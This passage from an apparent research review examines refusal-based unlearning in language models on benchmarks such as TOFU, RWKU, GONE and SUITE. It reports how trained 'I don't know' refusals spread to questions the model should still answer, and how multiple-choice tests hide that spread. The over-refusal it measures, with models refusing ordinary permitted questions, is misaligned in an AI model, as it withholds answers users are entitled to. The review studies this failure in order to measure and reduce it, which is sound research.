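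| Method | Authors removed | Utility, full fine-tuning | Efficacy, full fine-tuning | Utility, LoRA | Efficacy, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDK fine-tuning | 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| IDK fine-tuning | 10 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| IDK fine-tuning | 20 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| DPO variant | 2 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| DPO variant | 10 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
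| DPO variant | 20 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

LoRA preserves much more utility than full fine-tuning, but often because the model has learned to refuse less. With 10 authors removed, IDK fine-tuning with LoRA has a utility of 0.75 but an efficacy of only 0.26, so the model must still have answered many of the forget questions. The DPO variant forgets less as the forget set grows. With two authors, however, it forgot more under LoRA than under full fine-tuning and lost some utility.

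Yuan and colleagues also report the average of utility and efficacy. If that average is what they meant by balance, none of the four learning rates gave IDK fine-tuning a score above 0.51 with 10 authors removed. A model that refused questions about the forgotten authors and answered most questions about everyone else would have scored well above that. Lowering the learning rate may therefore have moved the model from refusing too much to refusing too little, with none of the four rates making it refuse questions about the first group while still answering those about the second.

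The LoRA run with 20 authors kept far more utility than full fine-tuning, 0.43 compared with 0.06. Its efficacy of 0.71 is consistent with a model that refuses questions about the forgotten authors. Learning to refuse 400 questions therefore does not always cause utility to collapse, but the loss is still large, since utility started at about 0.76.

### A 2026 repeat

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* repeated the baselines on TOFU while testing a new method. It used the same definition of utility, except for a small difference in how it averages answer probability, so the two sets of scores are nearly comparable. The model's utility was 0.76 before unlearning.

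| Method | Retain loss | 2 authors removed | 10 authors removed | 20 authors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDK fine-tuning | Correct answers | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| IDK fine-tuning | KL divergence | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| DPO variant | Correct answers | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DPO variant | KL divergence | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The scores closely reproduce those of Yuan and colleagues, including the slight recovery of IDK fine-tuning with 20 authors removed, so that recovery is less likely to have been an accident of one run. The table also includes IDK fine-tuning with KL divergence as the retain loss, which Yuan and colleagues did not test. This combination collapses in much the same way.

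This conflicts with the run by Wang and colleagues described in the previous section, where the same two losses left utility intact but the model may never have learned to refuse. Given the LoRA results, both outcomes could result from the same narrow trade-off, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm that.

The repeat also used Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, so it shows that the collapse is reproducible for this model and training recipe, but not whether newer models collapse at the same forget-set sizes. Yuan and colleagues and the 2026 paper both used a newer model, Llama-3-8B, but to unlearn real people, so those experiments differ from the invented-author ones in the source of the knowledge as well as the model.

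## Experiments on real people and facts

In TOFU, the experimenters taught the model every fact they later tried to remove. But a model learns about real people in pretraining, from text that its developers rarely publish, so nobody can list the passages that taught it about Stephen King. Jin and colleagues add that one fact may come from many passages, and that training on private text again to remove it could leak it a second time. Researchers therefore have to write the forget set instead of taking it from the training data, and the retain set can only be a small sample of everything else the model knows.

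Experiments on real people also lack a retrained reference model, which Yuan and colleagues consider impractical to build outside TOFU. Their study and Jin and colleagues' study instead compare each model with itself before unlearning. That comparison suits the study of over-abstention, but the models start with lower recall than the near-perfect level in TOFU. Llama-3-8B-Instruct starts at a ROUGE recall of about 0.78 on the real people in Yuan and colleagues' test.

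Real facts are also densely linked, so the refusal has to spread to some linked questions but not others. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize. The model should also fail when asked which physicist who developed relativity won a Nobel Prize, but it should still know that Einstein was a physicist.

### Twenty people at once

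Yuan and colleagues used an existing collection of real people whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct remembers in detail, with 20 questions and short reference answers for each. They chose 20 people to forget (400 questions) and 40 others as neighbors. They used 20 of the neighbors in the retain loss and kept the other 20 for testing, so the model saw no questions about the test people during unlearning. The retain set was as large as the forget set, so each pass could cover all of it, which isn't possible with TOFU's much larger retain set.

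The paper reports each baseline's best result across the unlearning task and several general tests, chosen from runs with three or five passes and three learning rates. The table gives scores for IDK fine-tuning using the ordinary loss on correct answers as the retain loss.

| Measure | Neighbors, before | Neighbors, after | Forgotten people, before | Forgotten people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
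| ROUGE recall | 0.780 | 0.0015 | 0.806 | 0.0018 |
| Answer probability | 0.338 | 0.355 | 0.390 | 0.374 |
| Answers that pass the entailment check | 63% | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| Similarity to the model's earlier output | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

After unlearning, the model does no better on questions about people it should remember than on questions about people it should forget. Yuan and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores to refusal templates. The output had no repeated words by their token entropy measure, which fits short, readable refusals.

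As in TOFU, the answer probabilities suggest that most of the knowledge is still there. On neighbors the figure even rose slightly, from 0.34 to 0.36, and on the forgotten people it barely moved. (The starting value is low partly because the reference answers are terse. For the question about Dario Argento's nationality, the reference is "Dario Argento is Italian", whereas the model's own answer adds his profession, date of birth and birthplace.)

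The collapse was also the best result from tuning. If any setting had made the model refuse questions about the 20 forgotten people but still answer those about the others, it would presumably have been selected instead.

The DPO variant did as badly on neighbors, with ROUGE recall at or below 0.005 whether the retain loss was the loss on correct answers or KL divergence. It did lower the answer probability, to between 0.20 and 0.22. Replacing the ordinary retain loss with the answer preservation loss kept neighbor ROUGE at 0.71.

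The model trained to refuse kept its arithmetic ability but stopped answering questions about people. Gradient ascent with the ordinary retain loss had almost the opposite effect. It left ROUGE on neighbors at 0.65, and 48% of the model's answers passed the entailment check, but the score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, dropped from 0.76 to 0.27.

In TOFU's run with 20 authors, which also had 400 forget questions, the model had begun to recover on retained authors. The real-person model shows no recovery. One likely reason is that some of TOFU's test questions could also be training examples, while the retain loss used none of the 20 test neighbors. Training on correct answers about one group of people evidently did little for the model's answers about another group.

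### What multiple-choice tests leave out

The same models were run on five general tests. The table also includes a version of IDK fine-tuning with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which Yuan and colleagues tuned the same way as for TOFU.

| Test | What the model has to do | Before | IDK fine-tuning | DPO variant | IDK fine-tuning, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | multiple choice, many subjects | 0.638 | 0.625 | 0.622 | 0.643 |
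| ARC-Challenge | multiple choice, science | 0.566 | 0.525 | 0.509 | 0.548 |
| TruthfulQA | multiple choice, common misconceptions | 0.361 | 0.324 | 0.318 | 0.355 |
| GSM8K | write out a solution | 0.755 | 0.745 | 0.725 | 0.776 |
| TriviaQA | write a short factual answer | 0.511 | 0.248 | 0.086 | 0.463 |
| Average of the five | | 0.566 | 0.493 | 0.452 | 0.557 |
| Model utility on neighbors | answer questions about other people | 0.615 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

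MMLU, the score researchers most often quote to show that a model still works, fell by about one point here, while the TriviaQA score halved. MMLU fell so little because evaluators usually score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options, rather than having it write an answer. They mark a question correct if the right option is the most probable. "I don't know" is not one of the options, so the model cannot refuse.

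Refusal training can also leave the ranking of the options untouched. A model turns a score $s_a$ for each possible next token $a$ into a probability by dividing $e^{s_a}$ by the sum of that quantity over all tokens. For two options A and B, this gives

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = e^{s_A - s_B}$$

Raising the score of a refusal opening such as "I" enlarges the sum and shrinks every other probability by the same factor, so the ratio between A and B stays the same. Suppose a model gives the four answer letters probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and refusal training then gives "I" a probability of 0.99. The letters fall to 0.006, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.0005. The evaluator still picks A, the most probable letter, and records a correct answer. A user who asked the model the same question in a chat would almost always get a refusal.

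Real training also shifts the other scores, which may be why accuracy on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA fell by about four points each. But multiple-choice accuracy, like answer probability, does not measure the spread of "I don't know" responses, because the evaluator supplies the answer in both cases.

TriviaQA exposes the spread partly because the model has to begin the answer itself. Another factor must be involved, because GSM8K also requires the model to write and its score dropped by only one point. A GSM8K word problem supplies its facts, while a TriviaQA question, like the forget questions, requires the model to recall a fact and give it in a few words. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this resemblance to the forget questions is why TriviaQA scores fall under methods that suppress answers. The explanation applies at least as well to refusal, and it supports the idea from TOFU that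 the model learns to refuse based on the form of a question.

A lower TriviaQA score doesn't by itself show that a model is refusing to answer. Negative preference optimization reduced the score to zero while its neighbor ROUGE stayed at about 0.5, and the entailment scores show that many of its answers were relevant but wrong. To tell whether a model is refusing, someone has to read the outputs or count the refusals.

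A good TriviaQA score doesn't rule out spread either. With low-rank adapters, IDK fine-tuning scored 0.46, close to the 0.48 of a model Yuan and colleagues trained with the ordinary gradient descent loss and no forget loss. Its average over the five general tests was the highest of any unlearning method in the low-rank comparison. But its utility on neighbors was zero, so at least one of the six scores behind that figure must have been essentially zero. In the full fine-tuning run that score was entailment, and it was probably the same here. The adapters seem to have confined the refusal to questions about people like those in the forget set, and only test questions about such people could reveal it.

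### One person at a time

RWKU tests refusal training on one famous person at a time. Jin and colleagues ranked well-known people by Wikipedia page views and kept the top 200. Their refusal training, called rejection tuning, uses no retain set. The model writes questions about the person and is then trained to answer every one with "I do not know the answer." Most of their scores are averages over 100 people.

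To find neighbors, Jin and colleagues followed the links on each person's Wikipedia page, then filtered the linked subjects by popularity and with GPT-4's help. For King, one neighbor is the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. GPT-4 wrote the test items, and the final set includes 11,379 about neighbors. Some are questions, such as who directed a film, and others are sentences with a blank to fill in, such as one that describes *The Shawshank Redemption* as "written and directed by ___ Darabont".

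The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Scores on the first four rows are ROUGE recall times 100.

| Test | Before | Rejection tuning, full | Rejection tuning, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten person, questions | 76.4 | 13.4 | 49.6 |
| Forgotten person, fill in the blank | 85.9 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| Neighbors, questions | 85.3 | 45.6 | 74.1 |
| Neighbors, fill in the blank | 95.6 | 86.9 | 87.3 |
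| MMLU accuracy | 65.7 | 65.4 | 64.5 |
| TriviaQA F1 | 53.5 | 59.3 | 58.2 |
| Variety of wording in open-ended replies | 705.8 | 588.1 | 667.7 |

The top four rows vary the form of the test item while keeping the subject the same, a comparison TOFU lacked. Both form and subject affected the results. With full fine-tuning, the model lost 82% of its score on questions about the forgotten person and 47% on questions about neighbors, but only 15% and 9% on fill-in-the-blank items. The loss on neighbor questions, which the model should still answer, was therefore about three times the loss on fill-in-the-blank items about the person it was supposed to forget. Jin and colleagues read the fill-in-the-blank result as evidence that the memory is still there. It also shows how closely the refusal is tied to the format used in training. The fill-in-the-blank items may also be easier, because the surrounding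 sentence gives hints.

MMLU scores again barely changed, but TriviaQA scores rose, whereas they fell steeply in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Two features of the evaluation could explain the difference. Jin and colleagues put six solved examples before each TriviaQA question, which shows the model that it should answer. They also scored the answers by F1, which penalizes surplus words, so a model that has learned to reply briefly can score higher even if its answers are no more accurate.

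Jin and colleagues measured fluency by the variety of word sequences in replies to AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended instructions. The score fell from 706 to 588, and they suggest that training on "I don't know" may impair the model's ability to generate text. This is one of the few tests of refusal training on something other than factual questions. But the score would fall whether the model declined some of the instructions or carried them out in fewer words, so the drop doesn't show whether refusal spreads to open-ended instructions.

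Some of the loss on neighbor questions may not come from training. Jin and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and instructed the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person. Its score on neighbor questions dropped to 46.5, almost the same as after rejection tuning. A model told to forget Stephen King may treat a film made from one of his books as part of what it should forget. A person might also be unsure where to draw the line, so RWKU's neighbor questions are a harder test than questions about unrelated people.

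Rejection tuning had almost no effect on the smaller model Phi-3 Mini. Scores went from 47.4 to 46.6 on questions about the forgotten person and from 61.4 to 61.5 on neighbor questions. The refusal didn't spread because the model failed to learn it. Phi-3's scores also had less room to fall, because Jin and colleagues had kept only test items that a Llama-3 model answered correctly.

### One fact at a time

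GONE narrows the target to a single fact. Dahal and colleagues took their facts from knowledge graphs, which store information as triples such as (Einstein, won, Nobel Prize). Their main results use Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. For each fact to forget, they wrote a direct question, paraphrases, an inverse question that starts from the answer, and questions that need two or three linked facts.

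The experiments measure spread by locality and refusal rate. Locality is ROUGE recall on retained facts about the same subject. The refusal rate comes from a pattern-matching program that searches the responses for refusals, with one figure for each model and format. The baseline closest to IDK fine-tuning is UL-DPO, a form of direct preference optimization that needs a refusal to pair with each true answer. The table shows results on Mistral-7B-Instruct for UL-DPO and for instructing the model to refuse. Forgetting is one minus ROUGE recall on the direct questions.

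| Method | Test format | Forgetting | Locality | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | questions | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0 |
| UL-DPO | questions | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Instruction to refuse | questions | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| None | fill in the blank | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0 |
| UL-DPO | fill in the blank | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Instruction to refuse | fill in the blank | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

UL-DPO made the model refuse about half the time without lowering its score on retained facts. That score, called locality, was 0.73, and since a refusal scores about zero, the model refused at most about 27% of the retained questions. Most of the refusals must have been on questions connected with the forgotten facts.

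Locality rose above its starting value under several methods, including gradient ascent, which raised it to 0.83 on questions. These methods can't have taught the model new facts about the subject, so the score must partly reflect how the answers are worded. ROUGE recall doesn't penalise extra words, and a longer answer has more chances to match the reference.

The instruction to refuse affected the two models very differently. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 71.5% of the time, and its locality fell to 0.27. Mistral rarely refused but still failed nearly all the direct questions, presumably by giving wrong answers.

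GONE's design makes spread hard to see because Dahal and colleagues kept the retained facts far from the forgotten one in the graph, so that nobody could work out the forgotten fact from them. If the model has to forget someone's place of birth, a retained question may ask about the person's profession but not about nationality. As a result, the model's internal representations of the forgotten and retained questions are fairly dissimilar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 and only 1.6% of pairs above 0.8. Their own unlearning method, which doesn't train refusals, left the retained facts closest to the forgotten ones with an average answer probability of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the most distant. Refusal training would probably do the most damage to the facts they excluded, such as nationality.

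The other choice is to count failure to answer the linked questions as successful forgetting. That is reasonable if the question depends on the forgotten fact, since a model that has forgotten who directed a film should not be able to name the director's country. But a model that had started to refuse every question about films would get the same credit, so the scoring does not distinguish spread among the linked questions from thorough forgetting.

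### How far refusal was learned, and how far it spread

The next table compares these runs by the share of its original ROUGE score that each model lost on questions. The GONE figures use the direct questions and the retained facts.

| Run | What the neighbor questions ask about | Lost on forgotten subjects | Lost on neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, one person | subjects linked to the person | 2% | none |
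| Llama-3-8B, one person, LoRA | subjects linked to the person | 35% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B, one person, full fine-tuning | subjects linked to the person | 82% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B, 20 people, full fine-tuning | other people | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Mistral-7B, single facts (UL-DPO) | distant facts about the same subject | 78% | none |

In the first four rows, models that learned to refuse more completely also refused more elsewhere. The exception is the GONE result, where Mistral learned to withhold most of the forgotten facts without losing the retained ones. That run also had the most distant retained facts, and Dahal and colleagues chose each method's learning rate by a score that rewards both forgetting and locality.

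The number of targets is the most likely explanation for the gap between the collapse in Yuan and colleagues' experiment and the milder spread in RWKU. Both experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the retain loss can't explain the gap because the experiment that used one had the worse result. With a single target, the model can tie refusing to one name, whereas questions about 20 people share little beyond their form. The same reasoning fits the collapse in TOFU between two and ten forgotten authors.

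RWKU's own test of this idea gave the opposite result. Jin and colleagues also removed 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people at once, and reported that rejection tuning remained stable and had no significant effect on neighbor knowledge, while gradient ascent began to wreck the model at 30 people. This is hard to reconcile with the 47% loss after removing one person. They may have meant that the effect was small compared with the collapse of the other methods. They may also have combined neighbor questions and fill-in-the-blank items into one score, which would have hidden part of the loss on questions.

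If the batch result holds, the test questions may explain it. Yuan and colleagues took the forget and neighbor questions from one collection, with 20 questions for every person, so the two sets probably differ in little except the names. In RWKU, the model wrote its own training questions, while GPT-4 wrote the test questions from Wikipedia text, and many of those concern films or places instead of people. The test questions therefore look less like the training questions, which would make the model less likely to refuse them. This would also explain why the score on questions about the forgotten person was still 13.4 after rejection tuning, but almost zero after IDK fine-tuning on 20 people.

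Both experiments used people the model knows very well. Jin and colleagues consider their reliance on famous people the main limitation of their benchmark. A private person who asks for removal is likely to appear in far fewer training documents, and neither experiment shows how far refusals trained on such a person would spread.

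## Tests with reworded and closely related questions

How much spread a test measures depends on how its questions relate to the retain set. If evaluators reuse questions from the retain set, the model may answer them only because it was trained on them. It could still refuse other questions on the same subjects, and the test would not show this.

*Unlearning That Lasts* reports two retain scores for the same models, so the scores can be compared directly. Its dataset covers five lesser-known historical topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars (fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland), the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas. It contains 100 forget questions and 500 retained questions on related subjects, with 400 of the retained questions used for training and 100 held out for testing. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct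 answered correctly after 60 training passes, averaged over several wordings of each question. A second language model judged the answers.

| Method | Retained questions used in training | Held-out retained questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 60.1 |
| JensUn, which trains a refusal | 49.2 | 50.4 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 58.9 | 48.8 |
| SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimization | 70.2 | 45.4 |

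After unlearning with SimNPO, the model scored 15 points lower on held-out questions but 18 points higher on questions reused from training, because the retain loss had taught it answers it had not known. With JensUn, it scored 3 points lower on the training questions and 10 points lower on the held-out ones. These scores count correct answers, so the drops include forgotten facts as well as refusals, but testing on training questions would hide refusals in the same way.

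Paraphrased questions test whether a refusal depends on the exact wording, and follow-up questions test whether the model maintains it. *RUBY* (2025) extends four existing benchmarks with prompts that combine forgotten and retained information. It argues that very dissimilar forget and retain sets make it easy to overestimate how well a method balances forgetting and retention.

### Ten wordings of 400 retained questions

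*Unlearning That Lasts* introduces JensUn, a method that trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about facts it should forget and to reproduce the original model's predictions on the retain set. Both objectives use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and, unlike KL divergence, has an upper limit.

This choice addresses the timing problem described earlier, in which the push to protect retained answers comes late. If the model currently gives a refusal token the probability $q$, the total size of the gradient on the token scores is

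$$\text{KL: } 2(1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{Jensen-Shannon: } q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}$$

At $q = 0.001$, the KL gradient is about 2 and the Jensen-Shannon gradient is about 0.007. With Jensen-Shannon, the refusal therefore develops slowly at first, which gives the retain term time to respond. In the paper's main run, which used ten passes and five paraphrases of each training question, accuracy on the held-out retained questions fell from 60.1% to 56.0% with JensUn and to 51.3% with a KL version.

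To look for refusals directly, the researchers then gave the unlearned model all 400 retained training questions, each in its original wording and nine paraphrases, and collected 4,000 outputs. The exact phrase "No idea" never appeared. Refusals in other words made up 3.4% of the outputs and repeated refusal words another 0.8%, for the total of 4.2% mentioned earlier.

The model refused none of the ten wordings for 88.2% of the questions. The refusals came from the other 47 or so questions, each of which it refused in three or four wordings on average. A test with a single wording would therefore have missed roughly two-thirds of the affected questions.

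The refusal rate also varied by subject. It was 0.5% for questions about space missions, 0.9% for eruptions and earthquakes, 2.8% for questions closely related to the Salem trials and 9.0% for questions closely related to the Cod Wars. The paper doesn't explain the high rate for the Cod Wars questions. It also reports no refusal rate for the model before unlearning, so the model may already have declined to answer some of these questions.

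Training covered all 400 questions, so these were the retained questions it was most likely to protect. The paraphrase results show that most of this protection survives rewording, but they don't show that it extends to questions about other facts. The held-out questions give only indirect evidence of that. If every answer lost in the main run was a refusal, the model refused about 7% of the held-out questions it could answer before. The same calculation gives 16% for the 60-pass run. Both figures are rough because newly correct answers can offset lost ones.

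The losses were larger when the retain set was less similar to the test questions. The researchers also used RWKU to remove knowledge of ten famous people from Phi-3 Mini, with passages about ten other people as the retain set. Accuracy on neighbor questions dropped from 60.8% to 42.4%. They did not count refusals in that test either.

Changing the refusal from "No idea" to "Don't know that" made little difference to the results the researchers reported. The model still revealed none of the forgotten facts in answer to any paraphrased question. Its replies to open-ended instructions scored 0.44 against the original model's, compared with 0.48 for "No idea", on a scale where 0.5 means equal quality. The researchers conclude that the method does not depend on one refusal phrase. However, they don't report how many retained questions the model refused with the new phrase, so this experiment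 doesn't show whether the wording affects how far refusals spread.

### SUITE: which resemblance triggers the loss

Much of the same research group later wrote *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, whose benchmark, SUITE, varies how the retained questions resemble the forgotten ones. SUITE has four forget topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The table lists the kinds of retained question, with examples for the Challenger disaster.

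| Resemblance to the forget set | Example |
|---|---|
| Same entity, different fact | "In what year did Space Shuttle Challenger perform its first flight?" |
| Related subject, in 15 levels of distance | Questions about the Columbia disaster or other space missions |
| Same sentence form | "How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?" |
| Same word | "What is the approximate depth of 'Challenger' Deep in feet?" |
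| None (general knowledge) | "In what year was Julius Caesar assassinated?" |

Each topic has 25 facts to forget. The test has direct, reverse and indirect questions about each fact, with 15 variants of every question. Reverse questions give the fact and ask for the topic, and indirect questions don't name the topic. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in response to any variant. Retention is the average share of correct answers to questions about facts the model should keep, using only questions left out of training. The five most distant levels of related subjects appear only in the test.

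This scoring separates a model that withholds a fact under one phrasing from one that withholds it under all of them. It also shows where retained answers disappear, but not whether the model refused those questions or answered them wrongly. SUITE tests unseen retained questions, each in only one wording, while the JensUn test used new wordings of trained questions. Neither paper counts refusals on unseen questions in several wordings.

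In the experiment with a narrow retain set described earlier, training with JensUn++, the researchers' own refusal method, cut accuracy from 44% to zero on facts about the shuttle Challenger that the training set left out. JensUn also scored zero on these facts. On the retained questions used in training, accuracy with JensUn++ fell only from 27.7% to 24.1%. When the researchers trained JensUn++ on the full SUITE data, which includes questions like the omitted ones, the score on the Challenger facts was 36%. JensUn++ trains the model to give a readable refusal, so most of the lost answers were probably refusals, though accuracy scores alone can't confirm this.

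### The JensUn++ recipe

JensUn++ keeps the Jensen-Shannon loss and adds several changes, some of which address causes of spread discussed earlier:

- **The refusal target** comes from the model's own replies to questions about things that don't exist, such as the currency of Thalvoria, with "Unfortunately," in front. For Llama it is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."
- **The first token** gets half the weight in both the forget loss and the retain loss, so a long retained answer no longer dilutes it.
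- **Delayed refusals** make up half of the forget examples on average. In these, the training text starts with part of the true answer and then switches to the refusal. The loss also pushes every position in that partial answer towards the first refusal token.
- **Loss balancing** shrinks the forget loss when its gradient on the token scores is much larger than the retain gradient, as it is early in training.
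- **Pairing** matches each retained question with a forget question in the same format. For example, a fill-in-the-blank forget question gets a fill-in-the-blank retained question.

The researchers also put up to two short solved questions before some training prompts. When the main question is retained, these can be forget questions answered with a refusal, so the model practises answering right after a refusal. This could help with the failure reported in *SEPS*, where models often refused the second of two retained questions in one prompt, but the researchers did not test the effect of the solved questions separately.

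They did test other parts by removing or changing one at a time, using the Challenger topic and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Forget facts still revealed | Retained questions correct | Other facts about the shuttle correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 51.1 | 44 |
| Full recipe | 0 | 50.5 | 36 |
| No pairing | 0 | 48.0 | 36 |
| No questions with the same sentence form | 0 | 48.5 | 36 |
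| No general-knowledge questions | 0 | 50.0 | 32 |
| No questions with a shared word | 0 | 49.5 | 40 |
| No delayed refusals | 48 | 50.6 | 36 |
| Refusal starts with "Actually," | 0 | 47.5 | 28 |
| Refusal has no opening word added | 8 | 49.2 | 32 |

Of the three kinds of training question, those with the same sentence form mattered most for retention overall. Removing them also lowered accuracy on the ten nearest levels of related subjects from 34.4% to 30.8%. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can learn to refuse questions based on their form. The questions with a shared word mattered less. The researchers suggest this may be because other retained questions already contained "Challenger".

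But the differences are small. The last column rests on 25 questions, so one answer changes it by 4 points, and the paper doesn't report how much the results vary across repeated runs. The experiment also left out the extra weight on the first token, so it doesn't show how much that weighting helps.

The wording of the refusal had a larger effect here than the JensUn experiment suggested. Starting refusals with "Actually," instead of "Unfortunately," lowered retained accuracy by 3 points. Delayed refusals mainly improved forgetting. Without them, the training loss fell below 0.000001, but the model still revealed 48% of the facts in response to at least one variant of the question.

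### Four unlearning requests

Requests for removal may arrive over time, so the researchers also removed the four topics one at a time, in sequence. The table gives percentages averaged over the topics. "Near subjects" are the ten nearest levels of related subjects, and "far subjects" are the five levels that appear only in the test.

| Model and method | Forget facts still revealed | All retained | Same entity | Near subjects | Far subjects |
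|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 95 | 53.2 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, JensUn | 14 | 50.0 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, JensUn++ | 3 | 51.6 | 38.7 | 40.1 | 54.6 |
| Ministral-3-3B, before | 88 | 53.1 | 38.7 | 40.5 | 58.8 |
| Ministral-3-3B, JensUn | 4 | 47.9 | 24.0 | 35.5 | 49.6 |
| Ministral-3-3B, JensUn++ | 3 | 50.1 | 29.3 | 37.0 | 53.0 |

JensUn++ did not cause a collapse like the one that followed IDK fine-tuning on ten invented authors or 20 real people. Its largest losses were on other facts about the same entity, where the number of correct answers to 75 questions fell from 33 to 29 on Llama and from 29 to 22 on Ministral. Ministral also lost almost 6 points on the far subjects. When the researchers removed all four topics at once, overall retained accuracy changed by between −1.8 and +0.6 points on the three models tested, including the larger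 Qwen3.5-9B.

It isn't clear which part of the design prevented a collapse. None of the ten methods compared was ordinary IDK fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether SUITE's training data would have been enough to keep that method's refusals from spreading. A retain set as large as the forget set can't be the whole explanation, because Yuan and colleagues also had one when they removed 20 people, though theirs contained only questions about other people.

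### Asking again after a refusal

A model may drop its refusal when the user asks if it is sure. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, researchers tested this on WMDP benchmark questions about hazardous biology. After each refusal, they asked the model "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and told it to answer only yes or no. A "yes" or another refusal counted as consistent.

The tests included RMU, which unlearns by pushing the model's internal activations on the text to be forgotten towards a random direction, and BLUR, an extension of RMU. The researchers followed RMU with either refusal training that included the answer preservation loss or their own method, ReVa. ReVa pushes the activations towards a direction taken from 20 prompts that the model had declined to answer after RMU. It doesn't train the model on refusal sentences.

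| Method | Refused at first | Refused in both rounds | Share of first refusals that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% | 83% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 75% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 98% |

Refusal training thus produced many refusals that did not last, even though RMU had already removed much of the knowledge. The researchers argue that training on refusal sentences teaches the model to link trigger patterns to "I don't know" and often fails on reworded forget questions. If so, the same training can make the model refuse neighbor questions while failing to refuse some paraphrases of the forget questions.

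The re-asking test used only questions about facts the model was meant to forget. Running it on questions the model wrongly refuses about facts it should keep could show whether users can get the answer by asking again. The follow-up would need to ask for the answer, because a yes or no shows only whether the model maintains its refusal.

The researchers measured honesty on retained knowledge in three ways, none of which isolates over-abstention. One is the number of world-knowledge questions the model answers correctly. That number falls when the model refuses too much, but also when it loses facts or stops following instructions.

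Another measure is the agreement rate, which is how often a model judges its own answer to a commonsense question to be reasonable. A model that refuses to answer and then approves its refusal would get full credit. The rate was 87.9% for the original model, 83.0% after RMU and refusal training, and 95.4% after BLUR and ReVa.

The third, the misleading robustness score, measures how well a model resists worked examples in which the right answer is always labelled A. It depends on the share of the model's normal accuracy that these examples remove, so a model can improve its score by getting worse at the normal task. A model that drops from 60% to 30% loses half its accuracy, while one that drops from 40% to 30% loses only a quarter and scores higher.

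### "I don't know" as an answer option

The researchers added a fifth option, E, "I don't know", to the multiple-choice forget questions so that models could decline to answer. Models trained with gradient ascent or its variants chose it very often, so they appeared not to know the answers.

Two controls showed instead that the training had made these models avoid options A to D, which left E. When the researchers replaced the text of option E with "I like the weather in California", the models still chose it at similarly high rates. When they shuffled the position of the special option, the rates fell to about 20%, the level expected from random guessing. In that test, the model trained with negative preference optimization chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the sentence about the weather 17.7%.

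After RMU and refusal training, the model refused 63% of the open questions but chose "I don't know" for only 19% of the multiple-choice ones. The multiple-choice rate also varied with the format of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 22.7 points, compared with 1.1 for the original model. The formats differed in details such as line breaks and option labels. One also reminded the model to choose E if it was unsure, so some of the variation could be a reasonable response to that instruction.

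Adding the option to retained questions, which the researchers did not do, would let a benchmark such as MMLU detect over-abstention. This test would need the same two controls, because a model that merely favours the last option would otherwise seem to be refusing.

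## Experiments that change the training examples

A retain loss can only protect answers through the examples it trains on, so the choice of examples may determine how far refusal spreads. In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) compared neighbor questions that share a profession, a personal link or a sentence pattern with the forget set. Other researchers have added general instructions unrelated to the forgotten subject. The table shows how each type of example relates to the forget question "When was J. K. Rowling born?"

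| Retained example | What it shares with the forget question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same profession | The subject is another writer | "On which river did Mark Twain work as a steamboat pilot?" |
| Linked entity | The subject has a connection to Rowling | "What was Emma Watson's first lead role?" |
| Same sentence pattern | The wording | "When was Nelson Mandela born?" |
| General instructions | Nothing in particular | Requests from Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and responses |

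If the forget set contains birth-date questions about Rowling and Stephen King, both with a refusal as the target, the model can satisfy both by refusing whenever someone asks when a person was born. The Twain question has a different form, so a model trained on it can name the river and still refuse to give Mandela's date of birth. Training on the Mandela question with its proper answer contradicts the refusal rule, because that question differs from the ones in the forget set only in the name. By the same reasoning, accuracy on the Mandela question should fall the most if training leaves it out.

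### Building the neighbor sets

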